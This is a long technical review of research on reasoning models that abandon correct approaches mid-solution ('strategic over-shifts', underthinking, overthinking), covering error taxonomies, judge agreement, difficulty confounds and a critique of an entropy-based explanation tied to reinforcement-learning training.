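One of the reasoning codes, "reasoning drift", applies when the model turns to an unrelated objective or spends a long time on activity that doesn't serve the task, such as tidying up its files instead of solving the coin problem. Despite the code's name, an over-shift to the greedy method doesn't qualify, because the model is still trying to find the fewest coins. The definition also explicitly excludes relevant exploration that the model later abandons.

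"Decision–action inconsistency" is closer. It applies when a model states a plan and later acts against it without explicitly revising the plan in between. The label would fit if the model had written the recurrence and then taken the largest coin without comment. It does not fit here because "wait, maybe take the largest coin first" is an explicit revision, and a revision counts no matter how bad the reason for it is.

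An announced over-shift to a bad method would therefore most likely count as a "reasoning error", because the model wrongly assumes that the greedy method gives the fewest coins. Zhou and colleagues found reasoning errors in 83.2% of the wrong attempts, making this the most common label, so it would not distinguish over-shifts from other reasoning errors. If the model went back and forth between methods without making progress, "repetitive cycles" might apply too. If the run then hit a token or time limit, "budget exhaustion" would record that, which no AlgBench code clearly does.

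AlphaDiana's way of counting is better suited to measuring how widespread a behaviour is. Each attempt counts at most once for each code, so a response that contains the same error in five sections has no more weight than one that contains it once. However, the percentages are shares of wrong attempts, so they leave out over-shifts that ended in right answers.

### One trace under three taxonomies

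The table applies each taxonomy to the original coin trace, in which the model abandons its own half-filled table for the greedy method. GrAlgoBench is for network problems, but the coin problem becomes one if each amount is a point and adding a coin is a link from one amount to another. The fewest coins needed is then the number of links in the shortest route from 0 to 6.

| Taxonomy | Labels that fit | Labels that seem to fit but don't |
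|---|---|---|
| AlgBench | Strategic over-exploration; incorrect algorithm; perhaps random guess | Execution unwillingness, because the model never refuses to do the steps |
| GrAlgoBench | Incorrect or suboptimal algorithm; perhaps missing elements, for the unfilled entries | Redundancy, because the model hardly repeats itself |
| AlphaDiana | Reasoning error; perhaps verification omission, because the model never settles its "maybe" | Reasoning drift, because the goal stays the same; decision–action inconsistency, because the model announces the change |

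Even the SOE label isn't certain here, because the model hardly searches for a better strategy and adopts the first alternative it generates. If o3 applied the definition strictly, it might label this trace only "incorrect algorithm". The labels from all three taxonomies would then describe the greedy method and omit the correct table before it. Anyone counting over-shifts would have to go back to the traces, because combining labels from different studies wouldn't identify them.

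### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Unlike the AlgBench and GrAlgoBench teams, Zhou and colleagues report how many recorded failures they excluded from their error analysis. Two people separately labelled 60 attempts that the system had recorded as failures. The team then removed 18, including six whose answers were correct or equivalent to the correct one. Those six are a tenth of the sample, which shows how easily sound reasoning can get into an analysis of errors.

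The remaining 42 attempts and 17 codes gave 714 yes-or-no decisions. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the two people 88.0% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. Those figures look high mainly because most errors are absent from most attempts, so two labellers who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two people, κ was 0.472, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 75%. Between the model and the people it averaged 0.538.

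Agreement was much lower on the errors that at least one person marked. The F1 score between the two people, which ignores cases where both answered "no", was 0.548, so when either of them marked an error, both did only about 38% of the time. The model agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other, with an average F1 of 0.608, but it matched one person on 91.5% of all decisions and the other on 84.5%.

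The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard. This result doesn't validate the SOE labels, because GPT-5.6-sol is much newer than o3 and its instructions required evidence for every label. The agreement figures also pool all 17 codes. If an error occurs in 5% of attempts, a judge that never marks it will be right 95% of the time, so good overall agreement can hide complete failure on a rare code.

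A second test by Zhou and colleagues is closer to what counting over-shifts would require, because its labels describe the purpose of each step in a trace, such as planning, reasoning or verification, regardless of whether the step is correct. An over-shift might appear as a return to planning in the middle of a calculation. On 55 steps where most of the human labellers agreed, GPT-5.6-sol chose the same label 50 times, or 90.9%. The team used this test to adjust its labelling instructions, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. Individual labellers agreed with each other only 63.2% of the time on average. The model's five disagreements with the majority involved the boundaries between reasoning, planning, verification and giving a final answer. A judge has to draw some of the same boundaries to decide whether a "wait" begins a check or a new strategy.

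## Do models abandon correct approaches on other tasks, and does it cost them the answer?

Only the AlgBench team has looked specifically for over-shifts, but since early 2025 other researchers have studied models that abandon good approaches to mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles. They found many cases, but showing that abandoning the approach caused a wrong answer is much harder. The effect on accuracy tends to look smaller in studies that control for problem difficulty.

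### Underthinking

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied early reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who measured token entropy.)

To split traces into thoughts, the team read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that often mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched every response for such phrases and classified each one as the start of a new line of reasoning or just a habit of style.

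On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, wrong responses used 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and switched thoughts 5.18 times as often, so their average thought was roughly a third shorter.

The models may have found good approaches and abandoned them, or they may not have understood the problems and tried one bad idea after another. To find out which, Wang and colleagues gave each thought, along with the problem and the correct answer, to two judges, both smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Each judge had to check the thought, carry it through to the answer if possible, and give a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

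The team tested this method on the last thoughts of 90 QwQ responses. It correctly classified 29 of the 35 thoughts that had led to correct answers (82.9%) and 45 of the 55 that had led to wrong ones (81.8%).

By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often an early one. That seems to show that models frequently abandon approaches that would have worked, but the judges' mistakes could account for much of it. They passed 10 of the 55 bad thoughts, or about 18%. If they erred at that rate on every thought independently, a response with six worthless thoughts would have a

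1 − 0.818⁶ ≈ 70%

chance of containing one that they passed, and the QwQ response that the paper prints as an example has 25 thoughts. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a problem once may misread it again, and this would make the effect smaller. The judges also missed some good thoughts. Even so, the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often models had the solution within reach.

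### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues also proposed a score for the share of a wrong response that comes after its first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ).

Here N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score, because the model had no correct approach to abandon.

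In their worked example, QwQ attempts a competition problem about two equations. Its first thought, which ends after 411 tokens, identifies the equations as similar to those of ellipses. This thought could have led to the answer, but the model switches to other ideas, writes about 7,270 more tokens and finishes with a guess. The response scores 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

The table gives average scores as percentages.

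| Test | QwQ accuracy | QwQ underthinking | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 underthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of MATH-500 | 84.3% | 58.2% | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.6% | 48.3% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on all three tests but had the higher underthinking score on two of them. Both results are possible because the score covers only wrong responses, and a more accurate model gives fewer of those. If DeepSeek-R1 answered each AIME problem once, its score there is an average over just eight wrong responses.

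The score measures wasted tokens, so it can be low for a serious over-shift. Suppose a model spends 900 tokens on a correct table, abandons it just before the last entry and guesses within the next 100. It scores 1 − 900/1,000 = 0.1. A model that has one good idea in its first 50 tokens and wastes the next 950 scores 0.95, although it was much further from a solution when it switched.

### Underthinking, over-shifts and overthinking

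The main difference between these behaviours is how much the model already has when it moves on. The examples use the coin problem.

| Behaviour | What the model already has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underthinking | A promising start | Asks which coin could go down last, then tries something else before writing a recurrence |
| Strategic over-shift | A complete, correct plan | Writes the recurrence, fills the table up to f(3), then takes the largest coin first |
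| Overthinking | The correct answer | Finds that f(6) = 2, then keeps looking for other ways to solve the problem |

An over-shift also counts as underthinking if the model hasn't reached the answer yet, but most cases of underthinking needn't be over-shifts. A thought could pass Wang and colleagues' test if a judge could finish it, even if the original model didn't know what to do next. So we can't tell from their figures how often models abandon a complete plan.

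Overthinking is often harmless, as when a model confirms its answer by a second method. It matters here when the extra reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which is a greater loss than abandoning a correct plan.

### Losing an answer already found

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They cut each trace at its line breaks and made the model answer after every piece by adding a sentence in which it announces that it has suddenly found the answer. If any of these forced answers was right and the final one was wrong, they called it harmful overthinking. If the final answer was also right, the extra reasoning was merely verbose.

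Most of the tests involved images, but two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, were tested on text alone. Qwen3 reached a correct answer but finished with a wrong one on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. InternS1 did the same on 20.3% and 33.3%. An ideal rule that stopped every trace at its first correct answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on the AIME problems from 58.3% to 91.7%.

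No real rule could do this, because it would need to know the answers in advance. Luck may also play a part. Qwen3's traces on GPQA had about 126 pieces on average, and each question offers four choices, so a model that can't decide between them has many chances to be right at some point. On the AIME problems, the ideal rule would have stopped after 30 pieces on average, while the full traces had 373. But in GrAlgoBench, the correct answer usually first appeared near the end of a response. A forced answer can evidently be right long before the model has solved the problem.

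Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more lost answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. But in their image tests, models lost the answer on 11% of solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of solved free-form ones. This makes pure guessing unlikely, though models may still waver between two or three plausible answers, which can happen in either format.

They also asked a judge what went wrong in 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests. Most went wrong through misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors weren't the most common cause for any model on any test. The faulty logic category included irrelevant detours and changes of answer without new evidence. Some of these could be over-shifts, but the labels don't separate them.

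A much smaller estimate comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At any point in a trace, they compare two probabilities:

- π, the chance that the model's answer would be right if it stopped now
- Φ, the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues.

The gain from stopping is π − Φ. A forecast of the final result isn't enough to decide whether to stop, because it gives only Φ. If Φ is 50%, stopping gains 25 points when π is 75% and loses 25 points when π is 25%.

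Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answered a mathematics problem correctly when forced to stop. They chose these points without looking at how the original traces ended, then let the model continue four times from each one. Since the model was right at every starting point, any wrong final answer meant that it had lost a correct one.

The continuations lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in particular problems. Twelve of the original traces had ended in a wrong answer, and new continuations from those twelve points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest. An ideal stopping rule would have added 1.8 points of accuracy for this model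 and 2.5 for a larger 7-billion-parameter model.

It isn't clear why the two studies differ so much. They used different models and mostly different tests, but harder problems don't seem to fully explain the gap. On OlympiadBench, where the 1.5B model got fewer than half the problems right, only 3.8% of traces went from an early correct answer to a wrong final one. The spacing of the forced answers may matter more. Zhou and colleagues asked for one every 512 tokens, while Caldarella and colleagues asked at every line break, which gave them many more chances to record a passing guess. The higher figures from Caldarella and colleagues probably include many answers that the models had never settled on.

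### Rejecting a correct solution

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (KONVENS 2025), Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif took three models' traces on AIME 2024 and split them at the words "Alternatively" and "Wait". After each piece, they inserted the correct solution, including the reasoning and the answer, as if the model had written it, and then let the model continue.

All three models often wrote long passages questioning the solution, though recognising it would have let them finish almost at once. Sometimes they discarded it and gave a wrong answer. On one hard problem, none of them settled confidently on the right answer. In one trace, the model accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens later, but gave lack of time as a reason.

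The correct, fully executed plan here isn't the model's own, so this may not be an over-shift, though it looks like an extreme one. A model that has been working on a problem one way can reasonably check a finished solution by another method that suddenly appears in its trace. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted text may not fit the way the models reason. They also report mainly how many extra tokens the models wrote, not how often the models rejected the solution, so we can't tell how common the worst cases were.

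Zhou and colleagues tried the opposite at 90 points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, inserting a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and named a wrong answer as correct. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, almost the same as the 94.4% without the false hint.

The two experiments suggest that a model's own earlier work can outweigh text that someone inserts later, whether that text is right or wrong. If so, a "wait" that leads away from a correct plan needn't lead to a wrong answer, because the model may well return to the plan. But the experiments used different models and problems, and neither started from a plan that the model had yet to carry out.

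### Does switching itself do harm?

Researchers don't regard every change of approach as a mistake. *Know Thy Reasoner*, a 2026 paper on how models explore, treats switching as useful because a model can learn from a failed attempt which approach to drop. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) links wrong answers to reasoning with too many branches or too few. The question is whether switching itself makes models do worse.

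The study of "Aha!" moments by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro has the most data on this. They counted a shift only when a trace contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real revision, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier idea. GPT-4o judged whether there was a revision, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human labellers on 18 of 20 traces.

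"Strategic Over-Shifts: Why Reasoning Models Abandon Correct Algorithms Partway Through" reports shifts in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500. One passage gives a rate below 0.3%, but the results tables support the higher figure. The model was right in 20.4% of the traces with a shift and 54.3% of those without. Most other models also did worse when they shifted, with exceptions on crossword clues.

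These traces may not show how DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons. The mathematics prompt limited each response to 750 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.5% for DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest problems in the same set, far above the 54.3% here. A model that changes its approach under this limit may run out of tokens before finishing the new one. GPT-4o also received only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later shifts.

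### The problem of difficulty

Hard problems make models both switch more and fail more, so traces with switches would have lower accuracy even if switching did no harm.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at easy problems and 100 at hard ones. It gets 90% of the easy attempts right and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not it switches approaches. It switches in 10 of the easy attempts and 80 of the hard ones.

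| | Easy attempts | Hard attempts | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a switch | 10 | 80 | 9 + 16 = 25 of 90 | 28% |
| Without a switch | 90 | 20 | 81 + 4 = 85 of 110 | 77% |

The gap is 49 points, and switching caused none of it.

Wang and colleagues found that responses contained more thoughts at each higher difficulty level in MATH-500. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking is more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers. Models get harder problems wrong more often, so you would expect underthinking to be more frequent in wrong answers even if it never caused one.

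The same thing can make long reasoning look harmful. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy among the traces still running at each length. For the 1.5B model, it fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points over that stretch. Accuracy fell because the traces that finished along the way were mostly correct, which left a growing share of harder problems.

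One remedy is to compare attempts at the same problem, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline and controls for temperature. The table shows the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a shift, before and after this adjustment.

| Model (mathematics problems) | Raw difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
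| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

More than half of the difference disappears for each model. Shifting may cause the rest, but so may early mistakes. If a model makes an early mistake in one attempt at a problem but not in another, it is more likely both to change course and to get the answer wrong in the attempt with the mistake. The shift would then be a sign that the attempt was already going wrong, which is how d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro interpret it.

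Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied programming problems, the closest of these tasks to AlgBench's, in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They used a different label, "strategy shifting", for sentences in which the reasoning model explicitly abandoned or replaced its current approach. Three small language models labeled every sentence of a trace. The three models agreed fairly well (κ = 0.72), but they often disagreed about whether correcting an error amounted to a new strategy.

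The study is mainly about what happens inside the model. The model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, so a trace becomes a path. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how direct each path is by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by its total length. Longer paths are almost automatically less direct, so the researchers corrected for length. They also estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models.

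After the correction, the reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the rate of strategy shifting statistically accounted for much of this link. The connection was weaker in the other two. So a model that shifts often isn't necessarily wandering aimlessly. But the researchers call this result descriptive and didn't test whether shifting changed the answer. The label also doesn't record whether the abandoned approach was correct.

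### When the abandoned approach could still have worked

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying over-shifts by using puzzles in which a program can check whether an abandoned approach could still have worked. Qwen3-8B solved logic puzzles about who lives in which house, planned sequences of actions, and played the 24 Game, where the player combines numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step of the trace into a standard form. A program then arranged the steps as a tree and worked out whether a correct solution was still possible from each branch.

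For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a model might start with 2 × 3 = 6. This branch can still reach 24, because 6 × 4 × 1 = 24. If the model drops it, the program records an abandoned branch, even if the model returns to it later. Dropping a branch is justified if it can no longer reach 24.

When the model abandoned a good branch, it used many tokens elsewhere before returning, a median of 20.8% of the trace. But this made little difference to whether the answer was correct. Among traces of the same length on the same type of puzzle, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high when the trace contained an abandoned branch. They were 2.9 times as high when the model had derived something that its earlier results ruled out, and about ten times as high when its final answer contradicted those results or the task.

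This is the best evidence so far that leaving a workable approach usually wastes effort without preventing a correct answer. It fits with *SteadyThought* (2026), in which training reduced the number of switches while preserving correct solutions. However, the comparison may understate the harm, because an abandoned branch makes a trace longer, and comparing traces of equal length removes some of its effect. The puzzles also differ in difficulty, and matching by length controls for that only roughly.

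A model can be on a branch that could still succeed without having a complete plan. After 2 × 3 = 6, for example, it may not have found that 6 × 4 × 1 = 24. Li and colleagues have a separate category for traces in which the model already has a complete correct solution and looks elsewhere. These traces were much less likely than others to end in a wrong answer (odds ratio 0.08), as expected when the model has already solved the puzzle. But in the typical failure on the 24 Game, the model had a correct solution and still gave an answer based on an impossible step.

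The study also shows that indicator words are unreliable. In about half of the steps flagged as underthinking because of these words, the model left a branch that could no longer succeed. Penalizing the words, one of the treatments for underthinking, would therefore discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones. The program's own flags are also doubtful. Human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the abandoned approaches it flagged, even though they could see both the text and the program's record of the steps behind each branch.

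A failed approach may also harm the answer by continuing to influence the model after it has backtracked. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that deleting failed branches from traces and having the models continue raised accuracy by roughly 8–14%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped less. In the coin problem, a model that tries the greedy method and then returns to its table might still be more likely to answer three.

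### Which comparisons control for difficulty?

| Study | What the researchers compared | Is difficulty controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Right and wrong responses to different problems | No |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Attempts at the same problem with and without a shift | Yes, in the adjusted results |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Internal paths on easier and harder problems | They measured difficulty, but didn't test the effect of shifts on accuracy |
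| Li and colleagues | Traces of equal length on the same type of puzzle | Partly |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Earlier and final answers in the same trace | Yes, but an early answer may be a lucky guess |
| Zhou and colleagues | Stopping and continuing from the same point | Yes |
| *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* | The same trace with and without a failed branch | Yes |

None of these comparisons starts from a complete, correct plan that the model is still carrying out, so the effect of a true over-shift on accuracy is still unknown. Zhou and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure it. In the coin problem, a researcher could cut the trace after f(3) and let the model continue several hundred times. Some continuations would go on to f(4), and others would begin with "wait" and change strategy. Because the text before the cut is identical, chance alone decides which token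 comes next, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups couldn't be due to the difficulty of the problem or to an earlier mistake.

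## Do low-entropy tokens cause it?

Sun and colleagues blame strategic over-shifts on the predictable tokens a model has to write when carrying out a dynamic programming algorithm. They support this with counts of the tokens near indicator words and a claim that training makes reasoning models favour uncertainty. But the counts have no baseline, and the most common training methods tend to reduce uncertainty. A narrower version of the idea could still be true, though nobody seems to have tested it.

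### The argument

The explanation has four steps:

1. To execute a dynamic programming algorithm, a model must write long runs of tokens that it can predict almost perfectly, such as digits and the brackets in `dp[i][k]`. Sun and colleagues call these tokens "necessary" because the model can't fill in the table without them.
2. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models follows a maximum-entropy principle, which favours uncertain tokens over predictable ones.
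3. A model trained this way tends to break out of long predictable runs.
4. It writes a word such as "wait" and starts on another strategy, even though its plan was correct.

Sun and colleagues write that training shouldn't penalise all low-entropy tokens alike, but they don't explain how such a penalty would later make the model change strategy.

The first step is well supported, because parts of mathematical expressions are among a reasoning model's most predictable tokens. But this predictability also makes a "wait" very unlikely in the middle of a calculation, so the switch has to come where the next token is less predictable, such as at the end of a line.

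Other research also places changes of direction at uncertain positions. *D-CORE* (2026), a study of models that use tools, lists "but" and "perhaps" among its highest-entropy tokens, much as Wang and colleagues did with "wait" and "however" in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. *SteadyThought* uses spikes in entropy to find switches. The hypothesis could still be true, but only if predictable tokens have a delayed effect, with a long run of them making a switch more likely at the next uncertain position.

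Sun and colleagues also argue that models do poorly on dynamic programming because training on problems and solutions doesn't teach them why the solutions have the form they do, so they can't work out the right states and recurrence. But in an over-shift, the model has already worked these out. Both failures may occur, on different problems, in which case predictable tokens could explain only some of the low scores.

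### Counting tokens near indicator words

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues selected the k highest-entropy and k lowest-entropy tokens in each response. They did not state the value of k. They then counted how often particular tokens from each group appeared within 10 tokens of "but", "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" or "however". They published the counts as heatmaps (coloured grids of numbers) for five Qwen3 models working on globally optimised problems.

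In Qwen3-4B's traces, the digit 1 appeared 8,966 times near "but", while "since", the most frequent high-entropy word in the chart, appeared 4,906 times. Sun and colleagues take such results as support for their claim that necessary low-entropy tokens interfere with execution.

But digits fill these traces anyway. Here is one line from the coin table:

f(6) = 1 + min(f(5), f(3), f(2)) = 1 + min(2, 1, 2) = 2

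It contains ten digits, so a "wait" at the start of the next line would have several of them nearby whatever made the model write it. To find out whether there is a real association, you need to know how common the digits are elsewhere in the same traces:

ratio = (frequency near indicator words) / (frequency in random windows of the same length)

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 windows of 20 tokens around "wait", and 9,000 of the 20,000 tokens (45%) are low-entropy digits or brackets. If 45% of the tokens in random windows from the same traces are also low-entropy, the ratio is 1 and there is no association. If 60% are, the ratio is 0.75 and low-entropy tokens are rarer near "wait" than elsewhere. The count near "wait" is 9,000 in both cases. Sun and colleagues report only counts like this, so their heatmaps can't show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

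Comparing single tokens also favours digits, because all numbers are written with the same ten digits, while the high-entropy positions are spread over many different words. Even if both groups were equally common near "but", the digit 1 would probably appear there more often than any single word.

Another problem is that the window covers text on both sides of the indicator word, so it includes the digits in "wait, f(3) is 1". Those digits can't have caused the "wait" because they come after it. Counting only the tokens before the word would be a simple improvement.

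The benchmark's scores on prefix sums, which are running totals of a list, suggest that predictable tokens aren't enough to cause over-shifts on their own. Prefix sums also require long runs of digits and brackets, so if such runs regularly led models to abandon correct algorithms, you would expect models to struggle with these problems too. Yet Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each solved 93% of them, and Qwen3-235B solved 95%. (Qwen3-32B solved only 45%, which is hard to explain on any theory.) The comparison isn't decisive, because the prefix-sum problems may need much shorter calculations, and a score based on several attempts can hide many failures.

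### The Qwen3-8B heatmap

The chart for Qwen3-8B shows how much the comparison depends on which tokens are chosen. It covers 11 low-entropy tokens, all digits or brackets, and six high-entropy ones: "that", "for", "this", "let", "no" and the question mark. The last two columns of the table give the average count per token in each group.

| Indicator word | "1" nearby | "that" nearby | Average low-entropy token | Average high-entropy token |
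|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 419 | 231 | 212 | 149 |
| wait | 384 | 117 | 199 | 176 |
| however | 14 | 23 | 7 | 15 |
| maybe | 12 | 50 | 14 | 28 |
| perhaps | 8 | 72 | 7 | 37 |

The digits and brackets are more common near "but" and "wait", though the averages near "wait" are close. They are less common near the other three words, and "that" outnumbers "1" by nine to one near "perhaps". This fits the hypothesis poorly because "maybe" and "perhaps" are natural ways to introduce a new strategy, as in the contestant problem.

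The reversal isn't general, since the most common digit near "maybe" outnumbers every high-entropy word in the charts for the other four models. But those charts use different comparison words, such as "since" and "therefore" for Qwen3-4B and "proceed" and "simulate" for Qwen3-32B, and the paper doesn't explain the choice. The totals also vary widely. The count for "1" near "but" is about 21 times as high for Qwen3-4B as for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the researchers analysed more text or used a larger k. Without a baseline for each model, readers can't reliably compare the charts.

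Some of the low-entropy tokens are unrelated to filling in a table. In the charts for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, for example, the most frequent token near "perhaps" is "'t", which is predictable because English spelling requires it in words like "don't" and "can't".

Many of the indicator words may not mark a change of strategy. In the Qwen3-8B chart, the second most frequent token near "wait" is "no", with 312 appearances. Many of these probably come from "wait, no", which usually introduces a correction. Checks are common too, as Zhang and colleagues found on graph problems. A model that checks a table will write indicator words among digits. Sun and colleagues don't appear to have limited the counts to responses with the strategic over-exploration label, so the counts mix checks, corrections and real over-shifts.

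Even a high ratio would only be evidence of a correlation. To show that predictable tokens cause over-shifts, Sun and colleagues would have had to change the tokens or the training and see whether the model switched more or less often, which they didn't do.

### What would training for high entropy do?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does exist. The usual way to put it into practice is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping several options open. Instead of maximising the expected reward alone, training maximises

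expected reward + β × entropy,

where β sets the size of the bonus. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a widely used way to encourage exploration, meaning that the model keeps trying different approaches during training.

Under this rule, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the expected reward after choosing it. Suppose the model has to write a digit, and the right one leads to a reward of 1 while the nine wrong ones lead to 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy still writes the right digit 99.96% of the time. The bonus has to be much larger to cause frequent errors. With β = 0.5, the best policy writes the right digit 45% of the time.

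The same bonus matters much more when the options are almost equally good. At the end of a line, a model might succeed 80% of the time if it continues with its table and 70% if it tries another method. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of continuing are only exp(0.1/0.1) to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the best policy switches 27% of the time. An entropy bonus could therefore make over-shifts more common, but in this example it does so at the uncertain position between steps and leaves the digits almost perfectly predictable.

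In practice, a bonus can also disturb predictable tokens, because all positions share the same model parameters. Wang and colleagues argue against a uniform bonus for this reason. They varied the temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens while Qwen3-8B solved competition problems. More randomness at the high-entropy tokens helped, at least in moderation, but more at the low-entropy ones could make the model write nonsense, which is a failure of execution rather than an over-shift.

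### Why common methods lower entropy

Many developers don't use an entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues trained without one, although theirs is one of the papers Sun and colleagues cite for their entropy calculation. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), one of the most widely used training methods, has no mechanism for controlling entropy in either direction.

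GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the results. Each response gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't single out predictable tokens for a penalty.

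Reinforcement learning does usually lower entropy, though. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced this to the relationship between a token's probability and its advantage. Training lowers entropy when a high advantage makes an already likely token even more likely, and raises it when a high advantage goes to a rare token, because probability then spreads more evenly. The first case predominated throughout their training runs.

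Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar result for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Under a simplifying assumption, the expected change in entropy at a position is proportional to

−E[A × L × π].

Here π is a token's probability, A is its advantage, and L is its log probability minus the average log probability at that position. L is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones.

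Suppose a model has filled in the coin table up to f(3) and either continues or switches. The advantage of each choice is its success rate minus the average of 75%.

| Next step | Probability | Success rate | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with f(4) | 0.9 | 80% | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Write "wait" and switch | 0.1 | 30% | −0.45 | −1.98 |

A and L have the same sign in both rows, so both products are positive and entropy falls. The model becomes more likely to continue with its table. When a plan works and the model already tends to follow it, ordinary training should strengthen that tendency, but the hypothesis requires training to weaken it.

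But falling entropy doesn't always keep a model on its plan. If switching has often led to reward in training, "wait" may itself become the predictable next token, and the model would then over-shift with high confidence.

Entropy can fall quickly during training. Cui and colleagues tested 11 models from four families and found that after 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gains. They fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H with the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b, under which performance reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Researchers call this loss of uncertainty entropy collapse.

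Later work reports the same pattern. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy falls early under GRPO and PPO, an older method that GRPO builds on, and then keeps falling towards zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Rounding errors can also contribute to low entropy. PPO and related algorithms use clipping to limit how far each update can change a token's probability. Common training software rounds log probabilities to 16 bits, and Petrenko and colleagues show that this makes increases in probability look larger than they are. Rare tokens then reach the upper limit too soon, which holds back increases that would have raised entropy.

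### When developers do keep entropy up

Sun and colleagues' premise holds better for newer training methods, because many developers now try to prevent entropy collapse. One popular method, DAPO, changes the clipping limits so that an update can raise a token's probability by up to 28% but lower it by at most 20%, for example from 10% to 12.8% or to 8%. Petrenko and colleagues found that these limits keep entropy stable.

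Cui and colleagues instead restricted the updates for the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. One version kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had levelled off, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their own guide to running the method with the verl training software. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Such gains would be surprising if higher entropy made models abandon correct methods very often, although these tests don't require long tables.

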